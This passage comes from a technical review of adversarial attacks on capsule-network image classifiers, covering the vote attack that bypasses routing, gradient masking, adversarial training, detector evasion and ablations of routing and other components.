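where θᵢⱼ is that angle. A vote at a right angle to the output adds nothing to its length, however long the vote is and however much weight it has.

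Most votes for the true class had positive cosines on clean images but cosines close to zero on attacked images, so most votes for the right answer no longer counted. The attacker didn't have to reverse these votes, because votes that merely stop agreeing will mostly end up near a right angle. In 16 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions averages zero, with a standard deviation of only 0.25.

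Gu and colleagues also examined the wrong class with the highest output. Under attack, its supporting votes became longer, and the routing gave them more weight. The class was expected to gain because they chose it for its high output, but the coupling coefficients show that routing can help the attacker. Once an attacker has made the votes for a wrong class agree, routing-by-agreement strengthens that class just as it would a correct one.

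### Leaving routing out of the attack

A CNN did far worse than the capsule network under the same output attack. Gu and colleagues attributed the gap to routing, because they saw it as the main difference between the two designs, and conjectured that routing obscures the gradients an attacker needs. Dynamic routing is differentiable and involves no randomness, so if it does obscure gradients, they probably vanish or explode over its repeated rounds.

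One remedy was the smooth approximation that Athalye and colleagues had used against recoded pixels. Gu and colleagues considered this but thought several rounds of routing too hard to approximate. They instead averaged the votes for each class and attacked the squashed average:

ūⱼ = (1/N) Σᵢ ûᵢⱼ, Zⱼ = log ‖g(ūⱼ)‖

N is the number of primary capsules, g is the squashing function and Zⱼ serves as the logit. Any standard attack can then raise the cross-entropy loss for the correct label. The attacker omits routing only while making the image. Gu and colleagues tested the image on the complete network.

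This shortcut is closely related to the first round of routing. The design from Sabour and colleagues starts with equal weights, so with M classes the first weighted sum is

sⱼ = Σᵢ (1/M) ûᵢⱼ = (N/M) ūⱼ

In the earlier example with three parts and two classes, the average vote for A is (1, 0) and the first sum is (1.5, 0), which is 3/2 times as long. In the CIFAR-10 network the factor is 1,024/10, or 102.4. Squashing never changes which of two vectors is longer, so the averaged votes always favour the same class as the first round does. Later rounds tend to widen that class's lead, so an image that fools the average will usually fool the full network too.

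The equality holds only up to scale, and the scale differs between classes, which affects the attack. Suppose the first sum for the true class has length 3, which squashing reduces to 0.9. If every vote grows by 1%, this output grows by only 0.2%, because the squashing function is nearly flat there. The average vote has length 0.029, where the function is steep, so its squashed length grows by 2%. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so a scale shared by all classes would have no effect. In the output attack, however, a confident true class contributes little to the gradient, so the attack mostly raises the other classes. With averaged votes, lowering the true class matters as much as raising the others.

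The votes Gu and colleagues observed fit this account. Compared with the output attack, the vote attack produced more opposing votes and fewer supporting votes for the true class, and it further strengthened the supporting votes for the rival class.

They also tried two variations of the attack. Squashing each vote before averaging gave a robust accuracy of 4.06%, about the same as the main version. Computing a separate loss for each vote and averaging the losses gave 43.31%, which made the attack far less effective than one on the outputs. This happened because a few very strong votes dominated the gradient and the attacker neglected the rest. Leaving out the routing is therefore not enough, since a poorly chosen loss can weaken the attack much more than routing does.

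### Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and SVHN

Gu and colleagues compared the capsule network with an ordinary CNN, ResNet18. The two networks had nearly the same clean accuracy: 92.8% for the capsule network and 92.2% for the CNN on CIFAR-10, and 94.2% and 94.5% on SVHN. The perturbation bound was 0.031 on CIFAR-10 and 0.047 on SVHN, except for the L2 attacks, where it was 1.0. Each figure below is the accuracy under attack, averaged over five runs. MIM is BIM with momentum, so each step also follows the gradients of earlier steps.

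| Attack | CIFAR-10: ResNet18 | Capsules, outputs attacked | Capsules, votes attacked | SVHN: ResNet18 | Capsules, outputs attacked | Capsules, votes attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 16.6% | 44.55% | 26.21% | 14.57% | 58.32% | 49.16% |
| BIM | 0.15% | 24.43% | 8.12% | 2.9% | 50.25% | 31.46% |
| MIM | 0% | 21.69% | 9.20% | 0.06% | 40.09% | 14.22% |
| PGD | 0% | 17.3% | 4.83% | 0.06% | 34.82% | 8.11% |
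| DeepFool (L2) | 0.08% | 26.55% | 20.83% | 3.05% | 45.76% | 39.31% |
| Carlini-Wagner (L2) | 0.24% | 18.91% | 6.66% | 2.16% | 44.29% | 27.94% |

Attacking the votes lowered the capsule network's accuracy in all twelve comparisons. With PGD, the strongest of the L∞ attacks, accuracy fell to about a quarter of what it was under the output attack.

The L2 results are less conclusive. Changing the target to the votes improved DeepFool by only about six points. The Carlini-Wagner attack left 28% accuracy on SVHN even when it used the votes, although its limit of 1.0 was well above the average change of 0.60 that fooled the CapsNet in *On the Vulnerability of Capsule Networks to Adversarial Attacks*. The two capsule networks differ, but the attack probably stopped too soon.

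The FGSM figures for SVHN may be for a smaller bound than the stated 0.047. FGSM changes nearly every colour value by exactly ε, and the total change that Gu and colleagues list for these images works out to 0.031 per value. A smaller bound wouldn't favour either network, but it could make FGSM look weaker relative to PGD than it was.

Targeted attacks were harder. On CIFAR-10, targeted PGD produced the chosen label on 99.97% of images for ResNet18. For the capsule network, it succeeded on 65.9% when it attacked the outputs and 75.4% when it attacked the votes. On SVHN, the vote attack succeeded on 91.7%, compared with 68.9% for the output attack. A targeted attacker has to build agreement for one particular class, which the capsule design seems to make difficult, at least for these attacks. An untargeted attacker mainly has to break up agreement for the true class, since any other class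 can win.

Slightly shifting and rotating the images removed much of the capsule network's apparent robustness to the same attack. Gu and colleagues shifted CIFAR-10 images by two pixels and rotated them by up to 15 degrees. The network labelled 86.1% of these images correctly before an attack. The output attack cut its accuracy to 5.8%, compared with 17.3% on the original images, and the vote attack cut it to 1.15%. The 2017 capsule network also lost its lead under FGSM when the researchers trained it on MNIST and attacked distorted digits. Its accuracy was 15.6% under the output attack and 10.4% under the vote attack, compared with 10.2% for a CNN.

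### Evidence for and against the masking conjecture

An appendix on transferred images gives the best evidence that the output attack relied on misleading gradients. Gu and colleagues made adversarial images with PGD on one network and tested them on others. Images made on ResNet18 fooled a capsule network 97.5% of the time. The white-box attack on the capsule network's outputs had fooled it only 82.7% of the time, and the vote attack 95.2%.

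When transferred images fool a model more often than a white-box attack does, that is a known symptom of gradient masking. Gu and colleagues attribute the high transfer rate to the shared ResNet18 layers, which extract the primary capsules. That may explain why the images transferred so well, but not why an attacker with full access to the capsule network did worse. Images made on VGG19, a CNN with a different design, also fooled the capsule network 80.4% of the time, almost as often as the white-box output attack did.

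FGSM did worse than the iterative attacks, so another common symptom of gradient obfuscation is missing. This is only weak evidence against obfuscation, because *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022) presents a defence that obscures gradients without showing the usual five symptoms.

It is less clear that routing is responsible. The vote attack removes the routing but also changes the scale at which squashing happens, and Gu and colleagues didn't test the two changes separately. An attack on the outputs before squashing, with routing left in, would have shown how much each change contributes.

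The sizes of the BIM perturbations suggest a cause besides routing. BIM takes ten steps of equal size, so the total change is large only if successive steps mostly push in the same direction. On SVHN images for which every attack had succeeded, the absolute changes added up to an average of 59 for ResNet18, 33 for the capsule network when its outputs were attacked and 35 when its votes were attacked. Steps on the capsule network probably cancelled one another more often, and bypassing the routing by attacking the votes hardly reduced this.

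On CIFAR-10, Gu and colleagues report that the L1 size of the perturbations rises from 29 to 44, and they attribute this to the vote attack's more consistent gradients. But they also give an average L2 size of 0.675 for the same perturbations. In an image of 3,072 values, a perturbation with that L2 size can have an L1 size of at most about 37, so either the 44 or the 0.675 must be wrong.

Another way to test the conjecture is to remove routing from the network. If routing hides gradients, the network should then become easier to attack. Marchisio and colleagues replaced the three rounds of routing in DeepCaps with one. Under PGD, the one-round version was slightly less robust on MNIST and lost accuracy faster on CIFAR-10, as the conjecture predicts. Under the Carlini-Wagner attack it was more robust, and the average change needed to fool it on CIFAR-10 rose from 0.34 to 0.46. The PGD result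 is somewhat better evidence because the Carlini-Wagner attack ran for only a few steps, but the PGD result could also mean that routing improves robustness.

Gu's graph capsule network, described in *Explainability and Robustness of Deep Visual Classification Models* (2023), fits the conjecture poorly. It replaces routing with a single attention-based pooling step, yet it was more robust to adversarial examples than capsule networks with routing. The self-routing network that Hahn and colleagues tested also did well without a loop. Something made the output attack miss adversarial examples, but routing may be only part of the cause.

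### The time saved

Skipping the routing also makes each attack faster. On one Nvidia V100 graphics processor, Gu and colleagues measured these average times per CIFAR-10 image:

| Attack | ResNet18 | Capsules, outputs attacked | Capsules, votes attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 12 ms | 17 ms | 15 ms |
| PGD | 325 ms | 472 ms | 415 ms |
| DeepFool | 187 ms | 608 ms | 295 ms |
| Carlini-Wagner | 409 ms | 613 ms | 448 ms |

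Skipping routing cut the attack time by 12% for PGD and by about half for DeepFool. PGD still took 28% longer on the capsule network than on ResNet18, which Gu and colleagues attributed to software that handles convolutions more efficiently than votes.

Computing time was therefore not much of an obstacle to thorough attacks on this network. At 472 milliseconds per image, ordinary PGD takes 79 minutes to attack all 10,000 test images, and the vote attack takes about ten minutes less. An evaluator could easily have run both attacks, or used several random starts.

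### Adversarially trained capsule networks

Both networks were undefended in the experiments above, and ResNet18 had essentially no accuracy left under PGD. Comparing them after adversarial training is more useful because both then keep a good deal of accuracy. *Towards Robust Stacked Capsule Autoencoder with Hybrid Adversarial Training* (2022) lists other attempts to train capsule networks this way, one of which added thermometer encoding, the pixel recoding that Athalye and colleagues had defeated in 2018.

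Gu and colleagues trained both networks on images from an eight-step PGD attack and tested them with a 40-step attack. The attack used to train the capsule network targeted its outputs. Gu and colleagues also trained a second version of the capsule network on images from an attack that combined the output and vote losses.

| Network and training | CIFAR-10: clean | Outputs attacked | Votes attacked | SVHN: clean | Outputs attacked | Votes attacked |
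|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 79.45% | 43.91% | – | 87.9% | 36.05% | – |
| Capsules | 75.0% | 45.49% | 43.65% | 86.0% | 33.40% | 30.44% |
| Capsules, with vote loss added | 76.42% | 49.62% | 44.12% | 83.89% | 39.13% | 34.92% |

The capsule network no longer had the advantage it showed under ordinary training. On CIFAR-10, it scored 43.65% and the CNN scored 43.91%, which are effectively equal because each varied by more than half a point between runs. On SVHN, the capsule network was more than five points worse. It also had lower clean accuracy on both datasets.

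This first comparison may be slightly unfair to the capsule network. If the output attack has poor gradients, the capsule network trained on weaker adversarial images than the CNN did. Adding the vote loss should partly correct this. It raised accuracy under the vote attack by 4.5 points on SVHN, to about one point below the CNN, but by only half a point on CIFAR-10, which could be chance. Accuracy under the output attack rose more, by 5.7 points on SVHN and 4.1 on CIFAR-10, so an evaluator who used only that attack would have overestimated the benefit.

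Gu and colleagues found that training on the vote attack alone was ineffective. The attack does not use the routing, so the network can learn to route around the altered votes while remaining vulnerable in other ways.

Adversarial training also shrank the gap between the two attacks, from 12.5 points to 1.8 on CIFAR-10 in networks of the same design. If routing hides gradients, how well it does so depends heavily on what the network has learned. Confident outputs on the flat part of the squashing function would also produce this pattern, because adversarially trained networks tend to be less confident.

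### Getting past the reconstruction detector

Gu and colleagues also turned the vote attack on the detector that flags images with a large reconstruction error. They used the original CapsNet and the two-step R-PGD attack that Qin and colleagues had designed for it, but computed the first step's classification loss from the averaged votes. The second step still needs routing, because the decoder reads the winning output capsule. With untargeted attacks on Fashion-MNIST and a false positive rate of 5%, the results were:

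| Network | Success rate | Undetected rate | Successful attacks that escaped |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN+R | 100% | 92.1% | 92% |
| CNN+CR | 96.2% | 81.2% | 84% |
| CapsNet, outputs attacked | 89.7% | 78.2% | 87% |
| CapsNet, votes attacked | 95.6% | 86.1% | 90% |

Qin and colleagues had concluded that capsule networks always did better than convolutional ones under their attacks. On this dataset, the vote attack's different loss was enough to raise CapsNet's undetected rate above that of CNN+CR, though CapsNet still did better than CNN+R.

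About two thirds of the eight-point rise came from the vote attack changing labels that the output attack had not, and the rest came from the detector flagging inputs less often. This supports the earlier suspicion that the undetected rate on Fashion-MNIST was low in large part because the attacks on the classifier were weak.

The vote attack raised the undetected rate from 57.8% to 67.1% on MNIST and from 94.7% to 96.8% on SVHN. Gu and colleagues gave no CNN results for these two datasets, and their MNIST figures aren't comparable with those in the 2019 paper. Qin and colleagues had detected every successful plain PGD attack on MNIST, but a third of all images escaped detection in the newer experiment. A smaller perturbation bound could explain this, because fainter changes are easier for the decoder to reproduce.

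In the Fashion-MNIST experiment, a vote attack that ignored the detector had a success rate of 94.7% and an undetected rate of 55.3%. Both figures measure how often the defence failed. *Learning with Capsules*, a 2022 survey, misreports them as accuracy, describing a network trained to resist the vote attack that keeps 55.3% of an original 94.7% accuracy.

Some of the undetected images may count as deflected attacks. Gu and colleagues displayed a random selection of SVHN images with 0 as the target label and a bound of 12/255, about half of what Qin and colleagues used in their display. Some of the images had come to look like zeros, but others had not, especially those with large digits or thin strokes. The vote attack, though stronger, produced images that resembled zeros about as much as those from the output attack did. Gu and colleagues judged this by eye and did not ask outside labellers.

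### Capsule networks that the attack did not reach

Gu and colleagues did not test the three-detector model from 2020. Their loss could replace the classification loss in CC-PGD, the attack the model's designers used, but how much this would help the attacker depends on the dataset. The SVHN version of the model used a single round of routing, where averaging the votes changes only the scale. The attacker could gain more on CIFAR-10, because the model's low undetected rate there came mainly from attacks that failed to produce the target label, and the vote attack raised targeted success on Gu's own CIFAR-10 network by more than nine points.

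EM routing needs a different attack. Under dynamic routing, a long average vote means an active class. In the 2018 network, a class becomes active when its votes cluster tightly, wherever the centre of the cluster lies, so the length of the average doesn't matter. Gu and colleagues suggested attacking the separate activations that represent an entity's presence. An attacker could also run a single M-step with equal weights, which would be the closest counterpart to averaging the votes, and attack the resulting activation. Without such a test, the 2018 claim about matrix capsules remains untested against an attack designed for them.

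Designers of later capsule networks often tested them with ordinary PGD, although the vote attack was available. *OrthCaps* (2024) presents a network that removes redundant capsules and reports 9% higher accuracy than CapsNet under 40 steps of PGD on CIFAR-10. The paper also measures robustness by the time and the number of queries an attack needs. Time is a poor measure for capsule networks because slow routing lengthens an attack without making it less likely to succeed.

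### The edge that remained

Under ordinary training, the capsule network still did slightly better than ResNet18 after the vote attack, with 4.83% against 0% on CIFAR-10 and 8.11% against 0.06% on SVHN. Gu and colleagues declined to call this robustness. (A sentence in their results section appears to claim the opposite, but the word "not" is evidently missing, since their conclusion calls such a claim premature.)

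One of their reasons was that the capsule network has more parameters, because the matrices that produce the votes add about 1.3 million to a ResNet18 of roughly 11 million. This is a fair objection to crediting the capsules, though an increase of about 12% seems unlikely to account for much.

Their other reason was that a better attack might lower the accuracy further. Their own transfer experiment suggests that one already had, since the images made on ResNet18 left the capsule network with about 2.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10, roughly half its accuracy under the vote attack. If an image counted as broken when either attack fooled the network, accuracy would be no higher than that.

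## What routing and the other components contribute

If capsule networks remain slightly more robust to attack than CNNs, some part of their design should explain it. The explanation could be routing-by-agreement, the most obvious candidate, or another difference between the two architectures. In *Capsule Network is Not More Robust than Convolutional Network*, Gu, Tresp and Hu (2021) changed these parts one at a time and measured the effect.

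Their title sounds like a verdict on adversarial attacks, but they ran none. They tested whether networks recognise distorted digits, separate overlapping ones and represent a digit's pose compactly. They set adversarial robustness aside because the contest between attacks and defences made a firm conclusion difficult. Nobody should cite the title as a result about attacks, though the experiments do help to show what each part of the network does. They examined five parts:

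- the separate matrix that each primary capsule uses for its votes
- dynamic routing
- the squashing function
- the margin loss
- class-conditional reconstruction

### Distorted digits

Gu, Tresp and Hu tested the networks on distorted digits from the AffNIST dataset, following the 2017 test by Sabour and colleagues. They stopped training each network at about 99.22% accuracy on undistorted digits. Some of the capsule results come from an earlier paper, *Improving the Robustness of Capsule Networks to Image Affine Transformations* (Gu and Tresp, 2019).

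| Network | Parameters | AffNIST accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CNN from the 2017 comparison | 35.4 million | 66% |
| CapsNet | 13.5 million | 79% |
| CapsNet without routing | 13.5 million | 81.81% |
| CapsNet with shared matrices | 7.5 million | 89.03% |
| CapsNet with shared matrices, without routing | 7.5 million | 93.21% |
| CNN with average pooling | 5.3 million | 94.11% |

The CNN in the last row has the same two convolutional layers as CapsNet, then averages each feature over the whole image and applies one linear layer. It beat CapsNet by 15 points with well under half the parameters, so a weak baseline explains much of the 2017 result.

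The best capsule network in the table works in almost the same way. Without routing, a class capsule just averages its votes. If every primary capsule also uses the same matrix Wⱼ for class j, then

(1/N) Σᵢ Wⱼ uᵢ = Wⱼ · (1/N) Σᵢ uᵢ

The right-hand side is average pooling followed by a linear layer. On this test, the networks did better the closer they came to pooling, which discards the positions that capsules were supposed to preserve.

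For the component tests, Gu, Tresp and Hu started from the network with shared matrices and no routing, trained it without early stopping, and changed one part at a time:

| Change | AffNIST accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 93.55% |
| Add dynamic routing | 90.07% |
| Give each primary capsule its own matrices | 80.49% |
| Remove squashing | 80.42% |
| Reconstruct from all class capsules | 95.09% |
| Remove reconstruction | 93.49% |
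| Replace margin loss with cross-entropy | 94.67% |

Routing lowered accuracy by about 3.5 points, more than the variation between training runs, which was 1.5 points for the unchanged network and 1.0 with routing. Class-conditional reconstruction performed the same as no reconstruction. Unconditional reconstruction did 1.5 points better, but runs varied by about that much. The large drop without squashing may reflect a training problem, since accuracy on ordinary MNIST digits also fell, to 97.93%. In the supplement to *Capsule Network is Not More Robust than Convolutional Network*, changing the number and size of the capsules had no clear effect.

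CapsNet still beat the 2017 CNN, and Gu, Tresp and Hu attributed this to its larger filters, which were 9×9 pixels rather than 5×5. Their figures support this only in part. With 5×5 filters, CapsNet's accuracy fell to 70.3%, not far above the CNN's 66.1%. But enlarging the CNN's filters to 7×7 raised its accuracy only to 66.8%, and they gave no figure for 9×9.

### Overlapping digits and compact poses

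Routing raised CapsNet's accuracy on pairs of overlapping digits from 90.07% to 93.26%. Separate transformation matrices helped even more, since sharing them reduced accuracy to 86.44%. Reconstruction added about three percentage points, whether or not it was class-conditional.

Gu, Tresp and Hu argued that routing and separate matrices help on this task because they let the network model more complicated relations. Average pooling hurts performance because it mixes the features of the two digits, and the CNN that won on AffNIST did much worse than CapsNet. A different CNN, with fully connected layers and large filters, beat CapsNet by 97.11% to 95.18%. They showed that a suitable CNN can beat CapsNet at each task, but acknowledged that no single CNN won every test.

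To measure how compactly a network represents pose, they rotated a digit in steps and recorded how much each of the 16 numbers for its class varied. If pₕ is the share of the total variance in number h, the score is the divergence from an even spread:

Σₕ pₕ ln(16 pₕ)

The score measures how unevenly the 16 numbers vary, from 0 if they all vary equally to ln 16, or about 2.77, if only one varies. For rotation, CapsNet scored 0.0031 and a CNN with class-conditional reconstruction scored 0.0028. Adding squashing to the CNN raised its score to 0.0325. Gu, Tresp and Hu describe the CNN with squashing as equivalent to CapsNet without routing, so routing appears to make the representation less compact.

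All of these scores are far below 2.77, and the highest, for vertical shifts in the CNN with squashing, was 0.3192. Changing one number can make the decoder draw a thicker stroke, but a real change in the digit evidently alters many numbers at once.

### Networks that agree without routing

Gu and Tresp trained a CapsNet with all coupling coefficients fixed at the same value. During training, the votes for the correct class still came to agree more, and those for the wrong classes less. Ordinary training can therefore produce agreement without a routing procedure that rewards it on each image.

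They argued that the vote matrices can absorb the coupling coefficients:

Σᵢ cᵢⱼ Wᵢⱼ uᵢ = Σᵢ W′ᵢⱼ uᵢ, where W′ᵢⱼ = cᵢⱼ Wᵢⱼ

This is true for any one image. But routing computes new coefficients for every image, while W′ᵢⱼ stays fixed after training. The replacement works in general only if the coefficients hardly change from image to image.

Mitterreiter, Koch and colleagues (2023), in *Why Capsule Neural Networks Do Not Scale*, measured how much they change. Their study covered 121 architectures with dynamic routing, 81 for AffNIST and 40 for CIFAR-10. For a capsule that can send its vote to n capsules in the next layer, they computed

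D = (1/n) Σⱼ std(cⱼ) / √((1/n)(1 − 1/n))

where std(cⱼ) is the standard deviation of a coupling coefficient across images. D is 0 if the coefficients never change. It is 1 if the capsule always sends everything to a single target and uses all n targets equally often. Multiplying D by n gives a rough count of the targets among which the capsule really chooses.

In a network with four routing layers, this count was about 4.5 in the first layer, 1.7 and 1.8 in the two middle layers, and 3.8 in the last, which feeds the ten classes. In the best CIFAR-10 network with a single routing layer, it was only 0.62 out of a possible ten. Much of the routing was thus nearly fixed, as Gu and Tresp's argument requires. Peer and colleagues had likewise found that neither EM routing nor dynamic routing adapted to the input as they thought it should.

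*Why Capsule Neural Networks Do Not Scale* also casts doubt on whether each primary capsule represents a part. A capsule that does should be inactive when its part is missing, but in the AffNIST networks every primary capsule was active on every image.

### Routing against equal and random weights

Paik, Kwak and Kim (2019), in *Capsule Networks Need an Improved Routing Algorithm*, tested whether routing improves accuracy at all. They put a capsule layer on top of ResNet-34, a 34-layer CNN, and compared five routing algorithms with two crude substitutes. One gave all votes equal weight. The other drew each weight at random between 0.8 and 1.2. On CIFAR-10, the two routing algorithms from Hinton's group had these accuracies:

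| Algorithm | Equal weights | Random weights | 3 rounds | 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic routing | 90.86% | 91.09% | 88.41% | 86.49% |
| EM routing | 93.03% | 93.17% | 92.56% | 92.35% |

Only one of the five algorithms did better than both substitutes, and its lead was far smaller than the variation between runs. On smallNORB, Paik and colleagues also trained networks with three rounds of routing, then tested them with equal weights instead. Accuracy rose from 91.1% to 91.4% for networks trained with dynamic routing and from 91.2% to 91.6% for those trained with EM routing. These gains could be due to chance, but the networks clearly did not depend on the routing they had trained with.

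Paik and colleagues then measured how often routing changes the answer on MNIST by comparing the class with the largest output before routing with the class that received the most weight from routing. Both were correct on 95.75% of images, only one on 1.75%, and neither on 2.5%. Routing therefore mostly gave the most weight to the class that already had the largest output, as in the earlier example with three parts and two classes.

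More rounds make the weights more extreme. If aᵢⱼ is the dot product of a vote with the output for class j, each update amounts to

cᵢⱼ ← cᵢⱼ exp(aᵢⱼ) / Σₖ cᵢₖ exp(aᵢₖ)

The class with the best agreement gains weight in every round, and the formula has no term to stop this. In the three-part example, class A's weight is 0.82 after two updates and 0.9998 after ten. Paik and colleagues found that after ten rounds most of the weights in their networks had fallen to zero, so the weights no longer represented uncertainty about which whole a part belongs to.

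### Where routing helped

The best evidence for routing comes from the 2018 network with matrix capsules. Hinton and colleagues varied the number of rounds of EM routing on smallNORB. Gritzman (2019), in *Avoiding Implementation Pitfalls of "Matrix Capsules with EM Routing"*, rebuilt a smaller version of the network and ran a similar test. The error rates were:

| Rounds of EM routing | Hinton and colleagues | Gritzman |
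|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.7% | 13.8% |
| 2 | 2.2% | 4.6% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 6.3% |
| 5 | 3.9% | – |

In both networks, the second round removed most of the errors. This effect is much larger than any Paik and colleagues found, and it is hard to dismiss because it also appears in an independent implementation.

The networks' designs may explain the disagreement. Hinton and colleagues used one ordinary convolutional layer followed by several capsule layers, which did most of the processing. Paik and colleagues used a deep CNN whose features already made the classes easy to tell apart, so routing had little left to improve. Their smallNORB networks also overfitted and were only about 91% accurate, which makes them a poor test of what EM routing can achieve.

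The benefit may not all come from reassigning votes. In Gritzman's version, the sharpness setting λ ends at about 0.0005 after one round and 0.0014 after three, so a one-round network also has a much flatter activation function. The training loss also mattered. With three rounds of routing, Hinton and colleagues' network had an error of 1.8% when trained with their own spread loss, which pushes the correct class's activation above the others by a set margin. The error was 3.2% with the 2017 margin loss and 5.8% with cross-entropy, worse than their CNN's 5.2%.

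Mitterreiter and colleagues wrote that equal weights beat dynamic routing on both of their datasets, but their tables support this only for AffNIST, where equal weights were three to eight points more accurate in all 21 listed architectures. On CIFAR-10, routing did as well or better in all 21. Its lead was usually only a few points, but three of the deeper networks reached 66% to 76% accuracy with routing and only 13% to 21% with equal weights. Both tables list the architectures that did best with routing, which somewhat favours routing. Even so, whether routing helps or harms seems to depend on the network and the task.

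### Why capsule networks stayed small

In the original CapsNet, every primary capsule has a separate matrix for each class, so the number of parameters grows with both the image size and the number of classes. For MNIST, the matrices have about 1.5 million parameters. The same design for 224×224-pixel ImageNet photographs would have about 346,000 primary capsules and 1,000 classes, and Mitterreiter and colleagues estimate that its matrices would have 44 billion parameters.

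Using more convolutional layers to produce fewer primary capsules avoided this problem, but adding capsule layers still made the networks worse. Their best CIFAR-10 accuracy was 79% with two routing layers, 69% with four and 43% with six.

Many capsules in the deeper networks had died, meaning their output stayed close to zero on every image. In one AffNIST network, 29 of the 32 capsules in a layer were dead. The gradient for a capsule's matrix is proportional to the capsule's output, and the gradient for the output is proportional to the matrix. Once both are close to zero, training can no longer revive the capsule. Equal weights avoid much of this problem because every capsule keeps contributing to the next layer.

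Dead capsules are a different problem from gradient masking. A dead capsule passes no gradient to an attacker, but it also has no influence on the label, so the attacker loses no useful information.

The study examined dynamic routing with ten rounds and a slightly different squashing function. Other capsule designs have scaled further. DeepCaps reached 91.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and the best capsule result on ImageNet that Mitterreiter and colleagues knew of was 60%, when the best CNNs reached about 90%. The difficulty of scaling capsules helps explain why researchers have tested claims about capsules and attacks almost entirely on small images.

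### Which parts could explain the attack results

Few researchers have removed routing and then attacked the network. Marchisio and colleagues did so with DeepCaps and, despite the mixed results described earlier, concluded that dynamic routing adds little to robustness. On traffic signs, the Carlini-Wagner attack fooled DeepCaps on 98.8% of images with three rounds of routing, 84.1% with one, and 54.4% with self-routing in the last layer. But these attacks were probably too short, so the lower success rates may not mean that those versions were more robust.

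Gu and Tresp's work also bears on the conjecture that routing hides gradients from an attacker. They derived an approximation in which the path through the coupling coefficients only multiplies each vote's gradient by a constant. When they plotted gradients for randomly chosen votes in an MNIST network, treating the coefficients as fixed changed the gradients little. A constant positive factor would not affect PGD. Gu and Tresp checked the approximation only during ordinary training, but if it also holds for larger networks under attack, the repeated rounds of routing probably do not mislead PGD.

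Repeated routing cannot explain the results of the 2020 deflecting defence at all. The appendix to *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks* lists one routing iteration for the SVHN network and one for the CIFAR-10 network. With one iteration, all the coupling coefficients keep their equal starting values, and no vote gains weight by agreeing with others. Both networks have 16 primary capsules of 512 numbers each and 25 output capsules. Before squashing, output capsule j is

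sⱼ = (1/25) Σᵢ Wᵢⱼ uᵢ

This is an ordinary linear layer with outputs in groups of four for SVHN and eight for CIFAR-10. The classifier is effectively a CNN with grouped and squashed outputs, much like the CNN that Gu, Tresp and Hu considered equivalent to CapsNet without routing.

Targeted PGD nevertheless failed on about half the CIFAR-10 images. The cause must lie elsewhere, perhaps in the squashing, the losses or the training with a decoder, whether the failure reflects real robustness or misleading gradients. Attacking the average vote, as Gu, Wu and Tresp did in 2021, would probably not make the attack much stronger here. The weighted sum is 0.64 times as long as the average vote in the deflecting network, compared with 102.4 times as long in their network, so averaging would hardly change where squashing takes effect.

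The decoder and detectors are more plausible sources of the defence's results, but the decoder depends little on the winning class. Of the 25 output capsules, ten represent classes and 15 represent the background. The decoder receives four numbers from the winning class capsule and 60 from the background capsules on SVHN, and eight and 120 on CIFAR-10. Most of the reconstruction could therefore come from capsules that play no part in choosing the label.

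When Qin's team trained the CIFAR-10 network without the cycle-consistency loss, the cycle-consistency detector flagged 33.46% of clean images, too many to be usable. They therefore compared the full system with a version that had neither the loss nor that detector, and adaptive attacks got past the reduced version more often. They removed both at once, so the comparison does not show how much of the protection came from better training and how much from having a third detector.
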